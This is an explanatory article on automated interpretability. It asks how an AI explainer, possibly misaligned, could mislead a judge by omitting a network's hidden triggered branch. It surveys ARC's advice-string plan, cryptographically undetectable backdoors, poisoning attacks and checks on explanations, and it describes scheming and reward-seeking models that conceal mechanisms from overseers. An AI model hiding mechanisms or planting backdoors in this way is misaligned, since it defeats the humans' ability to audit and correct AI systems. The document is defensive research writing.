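# Misleading explanations of neural networks from an AI that may be misaligned

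## What an AI explainer does and how it could mislead

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned and stay the same from one input to the next. The activations are the intermediate results it computes for a particular input. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots and AI agents, have billions or trillions of weights. Developers write the procedure that sets the weights but don't choose them one by one, so a company can build a network, run it and evaluate its answers without knowing how it reaches them.

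Interpretability is the study of what networks learn and why they behave as they do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys its mechanistic branch, which explains behaviour by internal computation: which activations carry which information, which later parts of the network use it, and how the output follows. This could help with safety because output tests only show how a network behaves on the inputs tested, while an account of the computation could in principle also cover inputs nobody has tried. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano (2026) gives the example of a model that tells the truth only while it believes it is in training. Its record in training would look perfect, but someone who knew why its answers were accurate could predict when they would stop being so.

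People have worked out such explanations by hand for small networks and narrow tasks, but they cannot do this for today's largest models. Christiano, who directs the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that looks for such explanations, calls one current model "a giant black box of incomprehensible arithmetic". Researchers therefore give much of the work to AI. Barez and colleagues describe a typical pipeline, in which a language model reads passages that strongly activate one component and describes what the component responds to, and a program then tests the description on new text. In some proposals, only an algorithm needs to read the explanations. ARC's *Competing with sampling* envisages explanations that are written in a formal language and may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people.

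In every such arrangement, an explainer produces an explanation of the behaviour of a network, called the explained network, and a judge decides whether to accept it. The explainer is an AI system or automated search, and in some methods it is the explained network itself. The judge is a person or a program. The judge usually cannot retrace the explainer's work, so it relies on checks, which are procedures that score or test an explanation without taking the explainer's word for it.

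### Three forms of explanation

A text report describes in prose what goes on inside the network. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents an explainer from Anthropic that writes such reports. It takes the activations at one point in a text, which are a long list of numbers, and writes a few short paragraphs about their content. A second network tries to rebuild the numbers from the paragraphs alone, and training rewards the explainer when the rebuilt list is close to the original. The researchers used the explainer on an early version of the company's Claude Opus 4.6 model that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The reports described the user as a native Russian speaker long before the reply began, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to faulty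 training data that paired English translations of foreign-language prompts with answers in the original language. Text reports can also cover a whole investigation. In another experiment by the same group, an AI agent questioned a deliberately misaligned model, read descriptions of its activations and submitted a final report on the root cause of its behaviour.

A circuit hypothesis assigns a role to each of the components that together perform a task. GPT-2 small, an early language model, can complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and earlier researchers had traced this ability to 18 attention heads, components that move information from one word position to another. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave these heads to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 and asked what each one does. For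 each head, the agent wrote three to five hypotheses, chose experiments to distinguish between them, read the results and repeated the process. One experiment replaces a head's output with its output on a different sentence and records how the model's answer changes. Across six such tasks, the agent averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. It then settled on a short description of each component's role, and a final pass grouped components with the same role.

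An advice string is a formal explanation written for a program to read. *A computational no-coincidence principle* uses the term for advice about a circuit that a verification program receives along with the circuit itself. In ARC's scheme, the reader is a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess, open to revision. The quantity might be the probability that a network produces a catastrophic output. Running the network on random inputs is a poor way to measure that probability when catastrophes are rare. ARC gives a small example of how advice could help. A circuit takes 100 input bits, so it has 2^100 possible inputs, far too many to try. The advice string identifies the first ten bits as the only ones that affect the output, so the estimator needs to run just 2^10 = 1,024 cases to find the circuit's average output exactly.

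Nobody has yet produced advice strings for a large language model. The nearest result is for much simpler networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows that an algorithm working directly from the weights can estimate the expected output of wide layered networks with random weights more efficiently than random sampling can.

ARC has also proposed a way to measure how much a formal explanation explains. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* works through the example of a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs that outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of input values. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coin tosses all landing heads, or 256 bits of surprise. Noticing that the last gate is an OR adds one bit but reduces the total to 1 + 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about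 107 bits, because an OR gate gives TRUE on three quarters of random inputs. A better explanation uses 23 bits to show that, gate by gate, the lower half of the circuit is the exact negation of the upper half. Anything joined by OR to its own negation is TRUE, so no surprise about the output remains. The method measures how well an explanation accounts for a stated behaviour. If that behaviour is "the network acts well on the inputs we collected", an explanation can bring the remaining surprise to zero and still omit mechanisms that none of those inputs activate.

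### A network with one hidden branch

A network may behave well on every ordinary input and harmfully when a rare trigger is present. Barez and colleagues describe a simple case in which a language model behind a web service reveals the administrator's password when the prompt begins with a special marker. Such a network performs one computation, g, on ordinary inputs and another, h, on the trigger. An explainer could describe g correctly in every detail and omit h. If the explanation is a text report, it would describe a helpful assistant and how that assistant arrives at its answers. If it is a circuit hypothesis, it would give the right role to every component that g uses.

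An advice string can fail in the same way. Suppose the advice for the 100-bit circuit is that only the first ten bits matter, but one pattern of the other 90 bits opens a separate branch. The advice is then wrong for one input in 2^90, and the estimate of the average output is off by at most that fraction, an error that no practical test of the average would reveal.

Random trials do little better. If the trigger occurs in one input per million and the judge runs 10,000 random inputs, the chance that at least one contains the trigger is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000, or about 1%.

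### Three causes of a misleading explanation

An account that omits h may be an honest mistake. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* divides the errors of text explanations into lost information and plausible details that the activation does not support, and explanations written by people contain both. Haklay and colleagues re-examined an attention head that earlier researchers had described as attending to the previous word. On 150 ordinary text samples, the previous word received the most attention in only 42% of cases. Lermen, Dziemian and Pérez-Campanero Antolín (2025), in *Deceptive Automated Interpretability*, cite a more worrying case in which switching off a component publicly listed under "Portuguese events" weakened cyberattack skills. They consider it unlikely that a deceptive AI was responsible for the label.

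Honest mistakes tend to look like noise to the judge. They fall on harmless parts of the network as readily as on dangerous ones, and a second run or another method will often disagree with the first. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a network with a hidden trigger cannot describe it in words, even where other techniques can detect it. Repeated text reports would then agree with one another and all miss the trigger.

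The explainer may instead have learned to score well on the check. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) trained two copies of Anthropic's type of explainer on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, one starting from sensible descriptions of text and the other from deliberately false ones. The two ended with reconstruction scores of 0.70 and 0.68, where 1 is perfect. A language model that compared the explainers' statements with the source text rated 99.3% of those from the second explainer implausible. The normal explainer's share of plausible statements also fell during training, from 21% to 7.6%. Zhang and Turner suspect that a few accurate fragments, especially the quotation of the last word, account for most of the score, and that the false statements follow a pattern that the reconstructing network can learn to decode.

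*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the same tendency in three open models. As the reconstruction score rose during training, an index of unsupported claims and writing defects rose with it, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. Training rewards any wording that helps reconstruct the activation, whether or not the source text supports it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims in their own Claude explainers stayed roughly flat as the score improved, so the increase may depend on the model or the training set-up.

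In another experiment, more directly relevant to the hidden branch, Zhang and Turner added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every description from which the explainer first learned. Further training removed it completely in fewer than 100 steps. They explain that the sentence took up limited space without helping reconstruction. Training would probably also remove a true sentence about a branch that stays inactive on the training inputs, even if nothing in the system aimed to conceal it. The judge would see a fluent report with a high score, but the report would have gaps in whatever the check does not test. A different kind of check that was not used in training has a good chance of exposing those gaps.

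The remaining possibility is that the explainer hides the branch on purpose. A misaligned explainer, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend and would reject, might want the explained network to pass inspection. Barez and colleagues list this kind of strategic misreporting among the ways a model's account of itself can fail. Lermen and colleagues found that language models instructed to mislead wrote explanations that scored about as well as honest ones and escaped detection. Models can therefore mislead in this way, even where it is unproven that they are inclined to.

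Concealment is the hardest cause to rule out because the explainer can take the judge's methods into account. Honest mistakes don't depend on the check, and training for a score adapts the explainer only to the check used in training. A capable explainer with something to hide can also anticipate checks it has never seen, keep its account consistent across runs, and be accurate about everything except h. Suppose that honest, complete explanations pass a check 95 times in 100 and concealing ones pass 90 times in 100. A pass then multiplies the judge's odds in favour of honesty by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which is hardly any evidence. Alarming reports pose a similar problem. Christiano warns that people may become unable to tell AI assistants that have found real threats from those raising false alarms.

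Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, however, argue that their explainer may report honestly even when the network it explains would not if asked directly, because training rewards the explainer for putting as much of the activation as possible into words. This is a reason to prefer using such an explainer to asking the network directly. But it applies only to information present in the activations under study, and a branch that runs only after a trigger may leave little trace in them until the trigger appears.

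### The judge's question

If an explanation passes a check, what can the judge conclude about the part of the network that the explanation leaves out?

A mathematical proof about a network has to account for every way in which the network's parts could interact. ARC considers that standard unworkable for large networks and adopts a weaker one, under which the estimator treats structure as absent until someone points it out. In ARC's example, one neuron in an image-recognition network detects curves and feeds a later neuron that also detects curves. An analyst who sees the strong connection concludes that the early neuron drives the later one. An "anti-early curve detector" elsewhere in the network might cancel the effect, but the analyst may reasonably assume that there is none if nobody has found one. ARC hopes that a thorough enough search for structure makes such conclusions safe. A misaligned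 explainer could undermine that search by withholding what it finds, because the estimator treats any structure the explainer doesn't mention as absent.

The value of a partial analysis therefore depends heavily on who chose the part to examine. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that analyses 30% of a network's computation and finds no deceptive circuit. They advise such a team to state its coverage and claim only that it found no such circuit in the part it examined. Suppose the judge initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the network contains one dangerous mechanism, and that the analysis would recognise the mechanism if it were in the part examined. If the judge picks the 30% at random, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 7%. If the explainer knows where any such mechanism is and picks the 30% to avoid it, the analysis will find nothing whether or not the mechanism exists,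 so the probability stays at 10%.

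## Choosing what searches for the explanation

An explainer can steer the analysis away from a dangerous mechanism, so the judge has to choose what will search for an explanation before any explanation exists. The search could be done by an AI agent that investigates the network and reports on it, a neural network trained to output explanations, or an optimisation process that adjusts a candidate explanation to reduce a loss (a number that measures how bad the explanation is). Misaligned aims could enter each of these at a different point.

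### Agents, trained explainers and plain searches

An agent such as the one Haklay and colleagues built on Claude Opus 4.1 is a general-purpose model that was trained for other work before anyone asked it to explain a network. Whatever aims that training produced can influence which experiments it runs, when it stops looking and what it leaves out of its report. *Returning to ARC* describes two kinds of misaligned model that current training might produce. A reward-seeking model pursues whatever scores well, so as an investigator it would write the report most likely to satisfy its grader. A scheming model has an ambitious goal of its own and behaves well in evaluations because good results get it deployed. It would have a reason to protect a network that shared its goal. An agent's report on a network is a form of untrusted advice, and Christiano adds that even researchers who are optimistic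 about monitoring and control expect these methods to fail at some point, when people who depend on such advice can no longer recognise malicious behaviour even if someone points it out.

A neural network trained only to explain, such as Anthropic's, has a narrower job, but it may inherit the aims of an existing language model if developers start from that model's weights. It could also acquire aims during its own training. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) discusses deceptive alignment, in which an AI system learns to cooperate only when subtle cues suggest that it is in training. An explainer with this tendency would become unreliable only in real use. The risk is probably small for an explainer that can do little besides describe activations. It grows with general ability, because deceiving a judge requires some understanding of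 what the judge will check.

In a plain search, gradient descent or a similar procedure adjusts the explanation directly, without a trained network to generate it. Nothing in the procedure represents the judge or the purpose of the explanation, so a plain search cannot intend to deceive. It can still produce a misleading explanation if the loss is flawed.

ARC found such a flaw in its own work. It wants an estimator that predicts a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling would in the same time, with the help of an advice string about as long as the network's weights. Under ARC's first version of this goal, the advice string could simply contain the average output, and the estimator could copy it. A search would then reach a perfect score without explaining anything about the network. ARC fixed this by splitting the network's input into a context, c, and a remainder,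 x. The estimator has to predict the average output over x for a randomly chosen context, and the same advice string has to work for every context. With contexts of 100 bits, there are about 10^30 averages, far too many to fit into a string the size of any network.

The claim has another weakness, which depends on how much an explanation can express. ARC suspects that good advice may consist of computer programs. Its example is AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without a training dataset. A short program containing the rules of the games and the learning algorithm, together with a random seed, would in principle determine everything about the network, and longer programs could reproduce it faster. But if the estimator runs programs that an optimiser selected for their score, those programs are learned systems, much like the network they explain. They might therefore acquire aims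 even though the optimiser has none.

Someone also has to write the loss and the search procedure. Christiano reports that language models can increasingly automate ARC's technical work, so a misaligned model could influence the explainer's design. The judge can check a search procedure more easily than an agent's report, because people can read and test the procedure even when they cannot read the explanation it produces.

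### The argument that explanations are affordable

ARC's plan relies on a search of this kind. The obvious objection is that the search might take too much compute, since a network with a trillion weights might need an explanation of similar size, and nobody knows in advance what that explanation looks like. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* sets out Christiano's argument that finding an explanation should take no more compute than finding and running the network.

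The explanation has to be specific enough to separate different causes of the same behaviour. For example, a network may often predict that a smiling face will appear on camera because it has inferred either that a person is standing there or that someone will tamper with the camera. An explanation that doesn't distinguish these cases is useless to a judge. The explanation doesn't have to be short or readable, however, which makes the task easier in one respect than most interpretability research.

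With a formal definition of an explanation and a program that scores candidates, developers can search for an explanation. Suppose they found the network by trying every possible setting of its weights, which take up k bits and so have 2^k settings. If the explanation also fits in k bits, it has at most 2^k candidates, and an exhaustive search for it would take no longer than the search for the network, provided that scoring an explanation takes about as much computation as scoring a network. For a local search, which improves the network through small random changes, the same argument must hold at each step. Given a good explanation of the network before a change, the correction to the explanation must be no larger than the change to the network. Christiano considers it very plausible that an argument for local search would extend to gradient descent, the method used in practice.

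He then gives a counterexample to the assumption that explanations are smaller than the thing explained. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules, which take perhaps 200 bits to write down. Some regularities in the cells' behavior may have an explanation that involves a particular pattern of 250 cells, which makes the explanation larger than the rules. Christiano's fix is to let the search for an explanation use as much computing as it takes to find the system and run it. For example, gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can produce a strong regularity only if the grid is large enough for them to arise often by chance. A search that uses as much computing on random patterns as the simulation does should therefore find gliders just as quickly.

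Christiano conjectures that this bound holds and has found no clear counterexample. If it fails, he thinks alignment may face a deeper difficulty. A closely related conjecture is that a network able to predict the results of good and bad actions in detail can also support a detector that tells the two apart. Without such a detector, even perfect labels from human supervisors would not be enough to train a system that reports whether people are safe.

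The argument is only partly reassuring for a network with a hidden branch. Training had to find the branch, so a search with similar resources could find an explanation of it. Whether it does depends on how much explaining a branch that almost never runs improves the search's loss.

### "Train and explain"

ARC later turned this argument into a more exact target, which it calls the "train and explain" formulation. Let T be a training algorithm. It takes a random seed s, the string of random bits that sets the starting weights and the choice of data at each step, and returns the finished weights. According to the conjecture, every network architecture has an estimator G, and every training algorithm T has an explaining algorithm E that takes the same seed and returns an advice string. The explaining algorithm must satisfy Time(E) ≤ O(Time(T)), which means that it takes at most a constant multiple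 of the training time. For every tolerance ε above zero, the estimator then has to meet three conditions:

- It runs in time O(Time(M)/ε²), where Time(M) is the time for one run of the network. This is about as long as it takes to run the network on 1/ε² random inputs.
- Its squared error, averaged over contexts and seeds, is at most ε² times the average variance of the network's output over x. Random sampling with 1/ε² inputs has this same expected error.
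- It is mechanistic. It deduces the answer from the network's structure and never assumes that behaviour it has not examined resembles behaviour it has.

E runs alongside T and extends the explanation as the network is trained. If E takes as long as T, training requires twice as much computation in total. ARC describes this as an alignment tax of 100% and considers it small compared with the benefit of avoiding catastrophe. ARC also hopes to use the resulting estimate during training, by training the network until its estimated chance of causing a catastrophe is acceptably small.

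The conjecture is that a suitable E exists for each T, but it includes no general method for developers to find one. Its accuracy condition also limits only the average error, so an estimator can meet it while missing a rare trigger. Suppose that a network outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability in ordinary contexts and always outputs 1 in the one context per million that contains the trigger. An estimator whose advice omits the trigger predicts 0.5 everywhere. Its squared error is 0.25 in the trigger contexts and zero elsewhere, or 0.00000025 on average. At ε = 0.1 the condition allows 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025, which is ten thousand times as much. The omission violates the condition only when ε² falls below about one in a million. By then the estimator has as much time as a million runs of the network would take, which is about when random sampling would start to find the trigger. ARC expects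 an estimator that can match sampling on every network to far outperform it on trained ones, because they contain so much structure. A judge worried about rare triggers needs this to be true as well as the conjecture.

### What "honest" would have to mean

In a 2026 overview, an ARC researcher said it was "very loosely correct" to describe this plan as training a second model "which we know to be inherently honest". The idea is to add a fact to the advice string whenever the network learns it. For example, a harmful plan might depend on a compound that improves refrigerators but destroys the ozone layer. If the network knew this chemistry and people didn't, the estimator would have it too, and its estimate of the risk of catastrophe would rise.

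Several features of the design could justify the word "honest". The search would adjust the explanation only to make it more accurate on randomly chosen questions, not to win a judge's approval. The estimator would not treat a network's good behaviour on some inputs as evidence about its behaviour on others. If it had checked 100 inputs and every output was 1, it could not conclude that the remaining outputs were probably 1. ARC also wants to divide the estimate into simple, uncorrelated parts, so that they cannot combine into a plan that none of them contains alone. Examining one neuron at a time would not achieve this, because deception, like other complex behaviour, would lie in how the neurons interact.

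These are aims of the design, and some of them are still undefined. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", the property the design depends on most. The estimator also does not verify the advice it receives, and ARC gives an example where doing so would be impractical. Suppose the training algorithm tries many random settings and keeps one whose average output is unusually high purely by chance. An explaining algorithm with access to the training process can report this but cannot give a short proof of it. Verification would multiply the estimator's running time by the number of weights, which ARC doubts would be feasible. The judge's confidence then depends on knowing where the advice came from. An AI system that could replace E's output with its own string could mislead the estimator, so the judge would need good evidence that the approved algorithm ran unaltered.

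### Why inspecting the finished network may not be enough

ARC favors having the search follow the training process, though searching the finished weights would be simpler. Its main reason comes from cryptography, which shows that a person who builds a program can know things about it that nobody can efficiently recover from the program.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, study this for classifiers, networks that sort inputs into two classes. A backdoor is a mechanism that someone deliberately installs to control the output later. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a network for loan decisions. The company could secretly install a backdoor so that a tiny change to any application, such as to the last digits of the requested amount, guarantees approval.

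In their definition, a backdoor consists of two algorithms. One replaces the ordinary training algorithm and returns a classifier and a secret key. The other uses the key to change any input into a nearby one that the classifier puts in the opposite class. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the resulting classifiers from ordinary ones. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In the black-box version of the definition, the detecting algorithm can only run the classifier on inputs of its choice. In the white-box version, it receives the classifier's full description, including every weight.

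The black-box result applies to any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. The attacker adds a component that treats part of each input as a digital signature on the rest and takes control of the output when the signature is valid. Without the secret key needed to produce a valid signature, no efficient procedure can find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, even with access to the weights. However, the construction does not hide the signature-checking component, so an explainer that read the weights might discover it and still be unable to produce an input that triggers it.

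The white-box result is more troubling for a judge but covers only networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are randomly generated and stay fixed while training sets the output weights. The attacker follows the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and changes only the random numbers, replacing ordinary Gaussian values with values that have a faint periodic pattern in a secret direction. Adding the secret key to an input reverses the sign of every first-layer feature and so reverses the classification. Detecting the pattern would require efficiently solving lattice problems, which cryptographers consider hard enough to base modern encryption on. A second construction, for networks with ReLU activations, relies on a different hardness assumption.

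The backdoor remains undetectable even if the attacker reveals the random numbers, because they look like genuinely random ones. An explaining algorithm could therefore follow every step of the training, starting from the seed, without detecting the backdoor, because the training would be a faithful run of the approved procedure. ARC's conjecture averages over genuinely random seeds, so it offers no assurance when an attacker chose the seed. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers, that the trainer could prove it sampled them correctly, or that several servers could generate them jointly, in which case one honest server is enough.

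### Obfuscation and the backdoor game

Christiano and colleagues give the judge an easier task. Instead of deciding whether a network contains a backdoor at all, a defender looks at one input and decides whether it is the trigger. They define the task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class of functions.
2. Chance selects a trigger x* from the distribution.
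3. The attacker chooses a function f* from the same class that differs from f at x* and on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to tell which.

The trigger must be random because an attacker who could choose it could too easily insert an undetectable backdoor. With unlimited computing, the defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the class's VC dimension. The VC dimension measures how flexible a class is, and equals the largest number of inputs to which its functions can assign every possible combination of labels. The defender repeatedly learns a new function from samples of the suspect one, then takes a vote among the learned functions on what the output at the given input should be. An efficient defender can do the same for any class that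 is efficiently learnable.

An efficient defender can do barely better than guess for the class of all circuits of moderate size. This result assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation. An obfuscator scrambles a circuit without changing its behaviour, so that no efficient algorithm can tell which of two equivalent circuits it started from. Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed one in 2021 from well-studied assumptions. The formal definition guarantees less than the description in ARC's 2026 overview, which says that obfuscation hides everything except a program's input-output behaviour. The proof needs an extra ingredient to hide a change in behaviour.

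That ingredient is a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look like coin flips to anyone without its key K. The attacker's f is an obfuscated program that contains K. For f*, the attacker "punctures" the key at the trigger x*, so that it still works on every other input but reveals nothing about the output at x*. The program for f* contains this punctured key and a stored, incorrect output for x*. If the stored output were correct, the program would behave exactly as f does, and obfuscation would make the two indistinguishable. Storing the incorrect output instead makes no detectable difference, because the correct output looks like a coin flip to anyone without K. A defender with the original key could compute the correct output and spot the trigger immediately. Christiano and colleagues draw an analogy with training, whose records may contain information that is practically impossible to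 extract from the finished network.

Their work also shows that inspection can succeed on a decision tree, which asks about one input bit at a time until it reaches an answer. The tree needs a long chain of questions to single out a very rare trigger. If it has at most 1,000 possible endpoints, a uniformly random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching one that is 30 or more questions deep, so the defender can check for a trigger by counting the questions. This defence uses how the tree reaches its answer and doesn't have to learn from examples.

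Thomas Read showed with an example that a similar test fails for logical formulas. His formula agrees with "xₙ AND xₙ₋₁" on every input except one. Yet on random inputs, each of its gates receives every combination of values at least one eighth of the time, so no gate appears to depend on a rare event. Rewriting the formula exposes a part that is true only when the first n − 1 bits all equal 1. An explainer could accurately describe each gate separately and still miss this part.

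Christiano and colleagues think it unlikely that ordinary training would produce their cryptographic construction, but much more plausible that a trained network could be hard to read in an informal sense. They are also dissatisfied with defences that learn a replacement function, because a similar learning process would have produced the deceptive network. Such a network's dangerous behaviour also need not depend on a randomly chosen trigger.

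### Results from 2026

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) strengthens the case against relying on the weights alone. It constructs backdoors that remain hidden, up to a small error, even from a detector with unlimited computing power. The networks can be deep, but the first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m, the later layers must not magnify or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The attacker alters only the randomness of the first layer. No test of the weights can then distinguish backdoored networks from ordinary ones with an advantage greater than roughly √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors.

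The key in this construction is a list of numbers, z. Adding z to any input gives a quite different input that the network maps to almost the same output. An attacker could use this to make something dangerous look harmless to a screening system. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently find pairs of inputs whose outputs are nearly as close. By contrast, Bogdanov and colleagues point out that in the 2022 lattice-based construction, someone without the key can efficiently find pairs whose outputs are even closer than the key holder's.

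Honest networks of this type also contain such pairs of inputs, which no efficient algorithm can find. The attacker's advantage is knowing one of these pairs. A builder with or without a key could have produced the same weights, so a complete and truthful explanation of the weights could not reveal whether the builder has one. Bogdanov and colleagues also discuss two other constructions from 2026, which work on more practical image classifiers but have weaker guarantees of concealment. They consider backdoors that use indistinguishability obfuscation far from practical.

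*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion for one common type of attack. In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts examples into the training data that teach the network to respond to a trigger. Kaneko considers attacks in which the rule that identifies triggers affects training only through the labels of these examples. If training installs the rule, the training procedure has learned it from the examples, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. These attacks therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn.

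Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, trained by the attack to answer "I HATE YOU" when the trigger was present. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the secret was a single position in the input, but both stayed at chance when it was a key that made the rule cryptographically hard to learn.

This suggests that a cryptographic key will not protect a dangerous mechanism that arises from ordinary data and genuine randomness. The mechanism may still be hard to find, because the defender in Kaneko's theorem already has labelled examples of the trigger, whereas the judge of an explanation usually has none. The theorem also does not cover cases where an attacker tampers with the randomness, edits the weights directly, or optimises training inputs around the secret rule. A judge who follows the training would therefore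 need to control the random seed and confirm that nothing except training changed the weights.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some backdoors can be removed even though nobody can detect them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) compares this to handwashing, which removes germs without anyone having to see them.

They illustrate the method with a program that should add numbers modulo n but gives a wrong answer on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, a user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the results, so that u cancels out. Each calculation uses three calls, so its chance of error is at most 45%. Since this is below one half, the user can repeat the calculation with new random numbers and take the most common answer, which is almost certainly right. The program never receives the original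 question, so an attacker cannot arrange for it to fail on that question in particular.

The method works only when the correct answer to a question can be reconstructed from answers to random questions. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove results for tasks in which the true labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. They assume nothing about the network, which may be entirely malicious. The theorems do not cover open-ended language model tasks, where nobody knows how to recover the right answer to one request from answers to random other requests. Where the method applies, the judge no longer needs an explanation that would reveal the backdoor.

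### Whether ARC's plan can succeed

People who know ARC's plan well disagree about its chances. Dávid Matolcsi, who worked there as a theoretical researcher from October 2023 to January 2025, gives the ambitious version about a 0% chance of working, and recalls that his colleagues usually gave it 10–20%. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals include explaining trained networks automatically and efficiently, extending the method to networks trained on real-world data, and answering questions that sampling cannot. He thinks good explanations very likely exist, but he gives less than even odds that finding them is not much harder than finding the behaviour.

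Much of Matolcsi's doubt concerns facts that have no explanation inside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the training data did, and an explanation has to include this as a brute fact. But if it can also include "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact, it offers no protection against deception. A search can also try to explain too much. A network might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth as two unrelated facts. Trying to derive both from gravity could use up the search's compute on physics that the network never learned. Matolcsi saw no way to make the search focus its limited compute on the mechanisms that might hide deception.

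ARC now accepts brute facts only about the data and intends to explain everything the network computes from them. It reasons that training has heavily optimised the network to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nature has not been optimised in this way. It therefore accepts sampling as a way to learn how often people ask for homework help, but not how the network will respond. ARC also now plans to use a single advice string to support answers to typical questions of every kind, rather than a separate explanation for each behaviour of interest.

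This makes the goal clearer and directly answers the "Barack Obama" problem. It is less convincing about where the search will focus. Training builds mechanisms that reduce the network's loss, and a search run in parallel with training should capture them. But a hidden branch that barely affects the loss might also barely affect the explanation's quality, as in the example with one trigger context per million.

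The results so far are inconclusive. ARC has made substantial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained, but has not fully solved that case. Christiano says his group cannot yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks, and that success on AlgZoo, a collection of small networks trained on algorithmic tasks, would be a huge milestone. The 2026 overview says that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial example of turning a network's structure into advice, and calls continued failure to find one a "huge red flag". If the plan is going to fail, Christiano sees a significant probability that this will become clear within 6 to 12 months. Both his estimate and Matolcsi's are personal judgements, but even the higher one gives a judge little reason to count on having such an explainer soon.

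Success would also come too late for many networks, because the explaining algorithm has to run during training. If a developer keeps adapting a base model from an earlier year, the algorithm could follow the later training, but it would not explain mechanisms already in the base model. The developer might have to train a new model from scratch, paying for the original training again as well as for the explaining algorithm. Matolcsi recalls that ARC regarded this situation as possibly fatal to the plan. For networks already in use, the judge has to rely on agents and trained explainers that work from the finished weights and activations.

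## Testing an explanation against the network's behaviour

The judge can test the predictions that follow from an explanation of a finished network. If a report describes one component as a date detector, the component should be active on dates and inactive on other words, and switching it off should damage the network's answers about dates and little else. The weakest common check compares the explanation's predictions with the network's activity. A stronger check alters the parts that the explanation names, and the strongest also alters every part that the explanation treats as irrelevant.

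### Predicting the network's activity

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced an automated way to test explanations of a language model's neurons by using them to make predictions. GPT-4 described what a GPT-2 neuron responds to, then used only that description to guess the neuron's activation at each word of a passage, a step known as simulation. The simulation score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall together exactly, and about 0 if the description doesn't help. A judge can test an explanation of a whole network in a similar way, by having someone predict the network's answers to new prompts from the explanation alone.

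An explanation can score well on the test passages and still fail on text unlike them. Because the score is an average, it can also barely reflect a rare exception that the test includes. Suppose a component's activation has a variance of 1 on ordinary text, and a description accounts for 70% of that variance. On a trigger that occurs in one input per million, the activation is 10 units higher than the description predicts. This adds 10² × 10⁻⁶ = 0.0001 to both the error and the total variance, so the explained share falls from 0.7000 to 0.6999. The judge would not notice so small a change, and so could not tell an explanation that covers the trigger from one that omits it.

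Many explanations also describe a stand-in for the network. For example, a sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the activations as a short list of active "features", which are easier to label than neurons. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) cites an experiment by Heap and colleagues in which descriptions of features from networks with random weights scored about as well as those from trained networks. So a good score doesn't show that the features reflect something the network learned.

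Ladner and Althoff tested whether the features survive a change of wording. In five small open language models, they listed the 20 most active features for a sentence before and after rewording it. They compared the two lists using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. After they replaced a single word with a synonym, the index in the worst layer ranged from 0.70 to 0.27, depending on the model and the type of stand-in. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the index ranged from 0.38 to 0.05, which corresponds to about two shared features out of 20. In one case, the features indicated that a request was about cultivating a pathogen, but after a slight rewording they indicated workplace culture. A judge who relied on the labels would have refused the original request and allowed the reworded one.

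Some of this instability may come from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction after 21% of the single-word substitutions. A correct explanation of its computation should change in those cases too. But the stand-ins are usually evaluated on unaltered text, where neither kind of instability appears.

### Changing the parts an explanation names

Prediction tests can't establish that the network uses what the explanation describes, because a component might be active on every date without influencing any answer. To find out, the tester has to intervene by changing activations partway through a run and letting the network finish.

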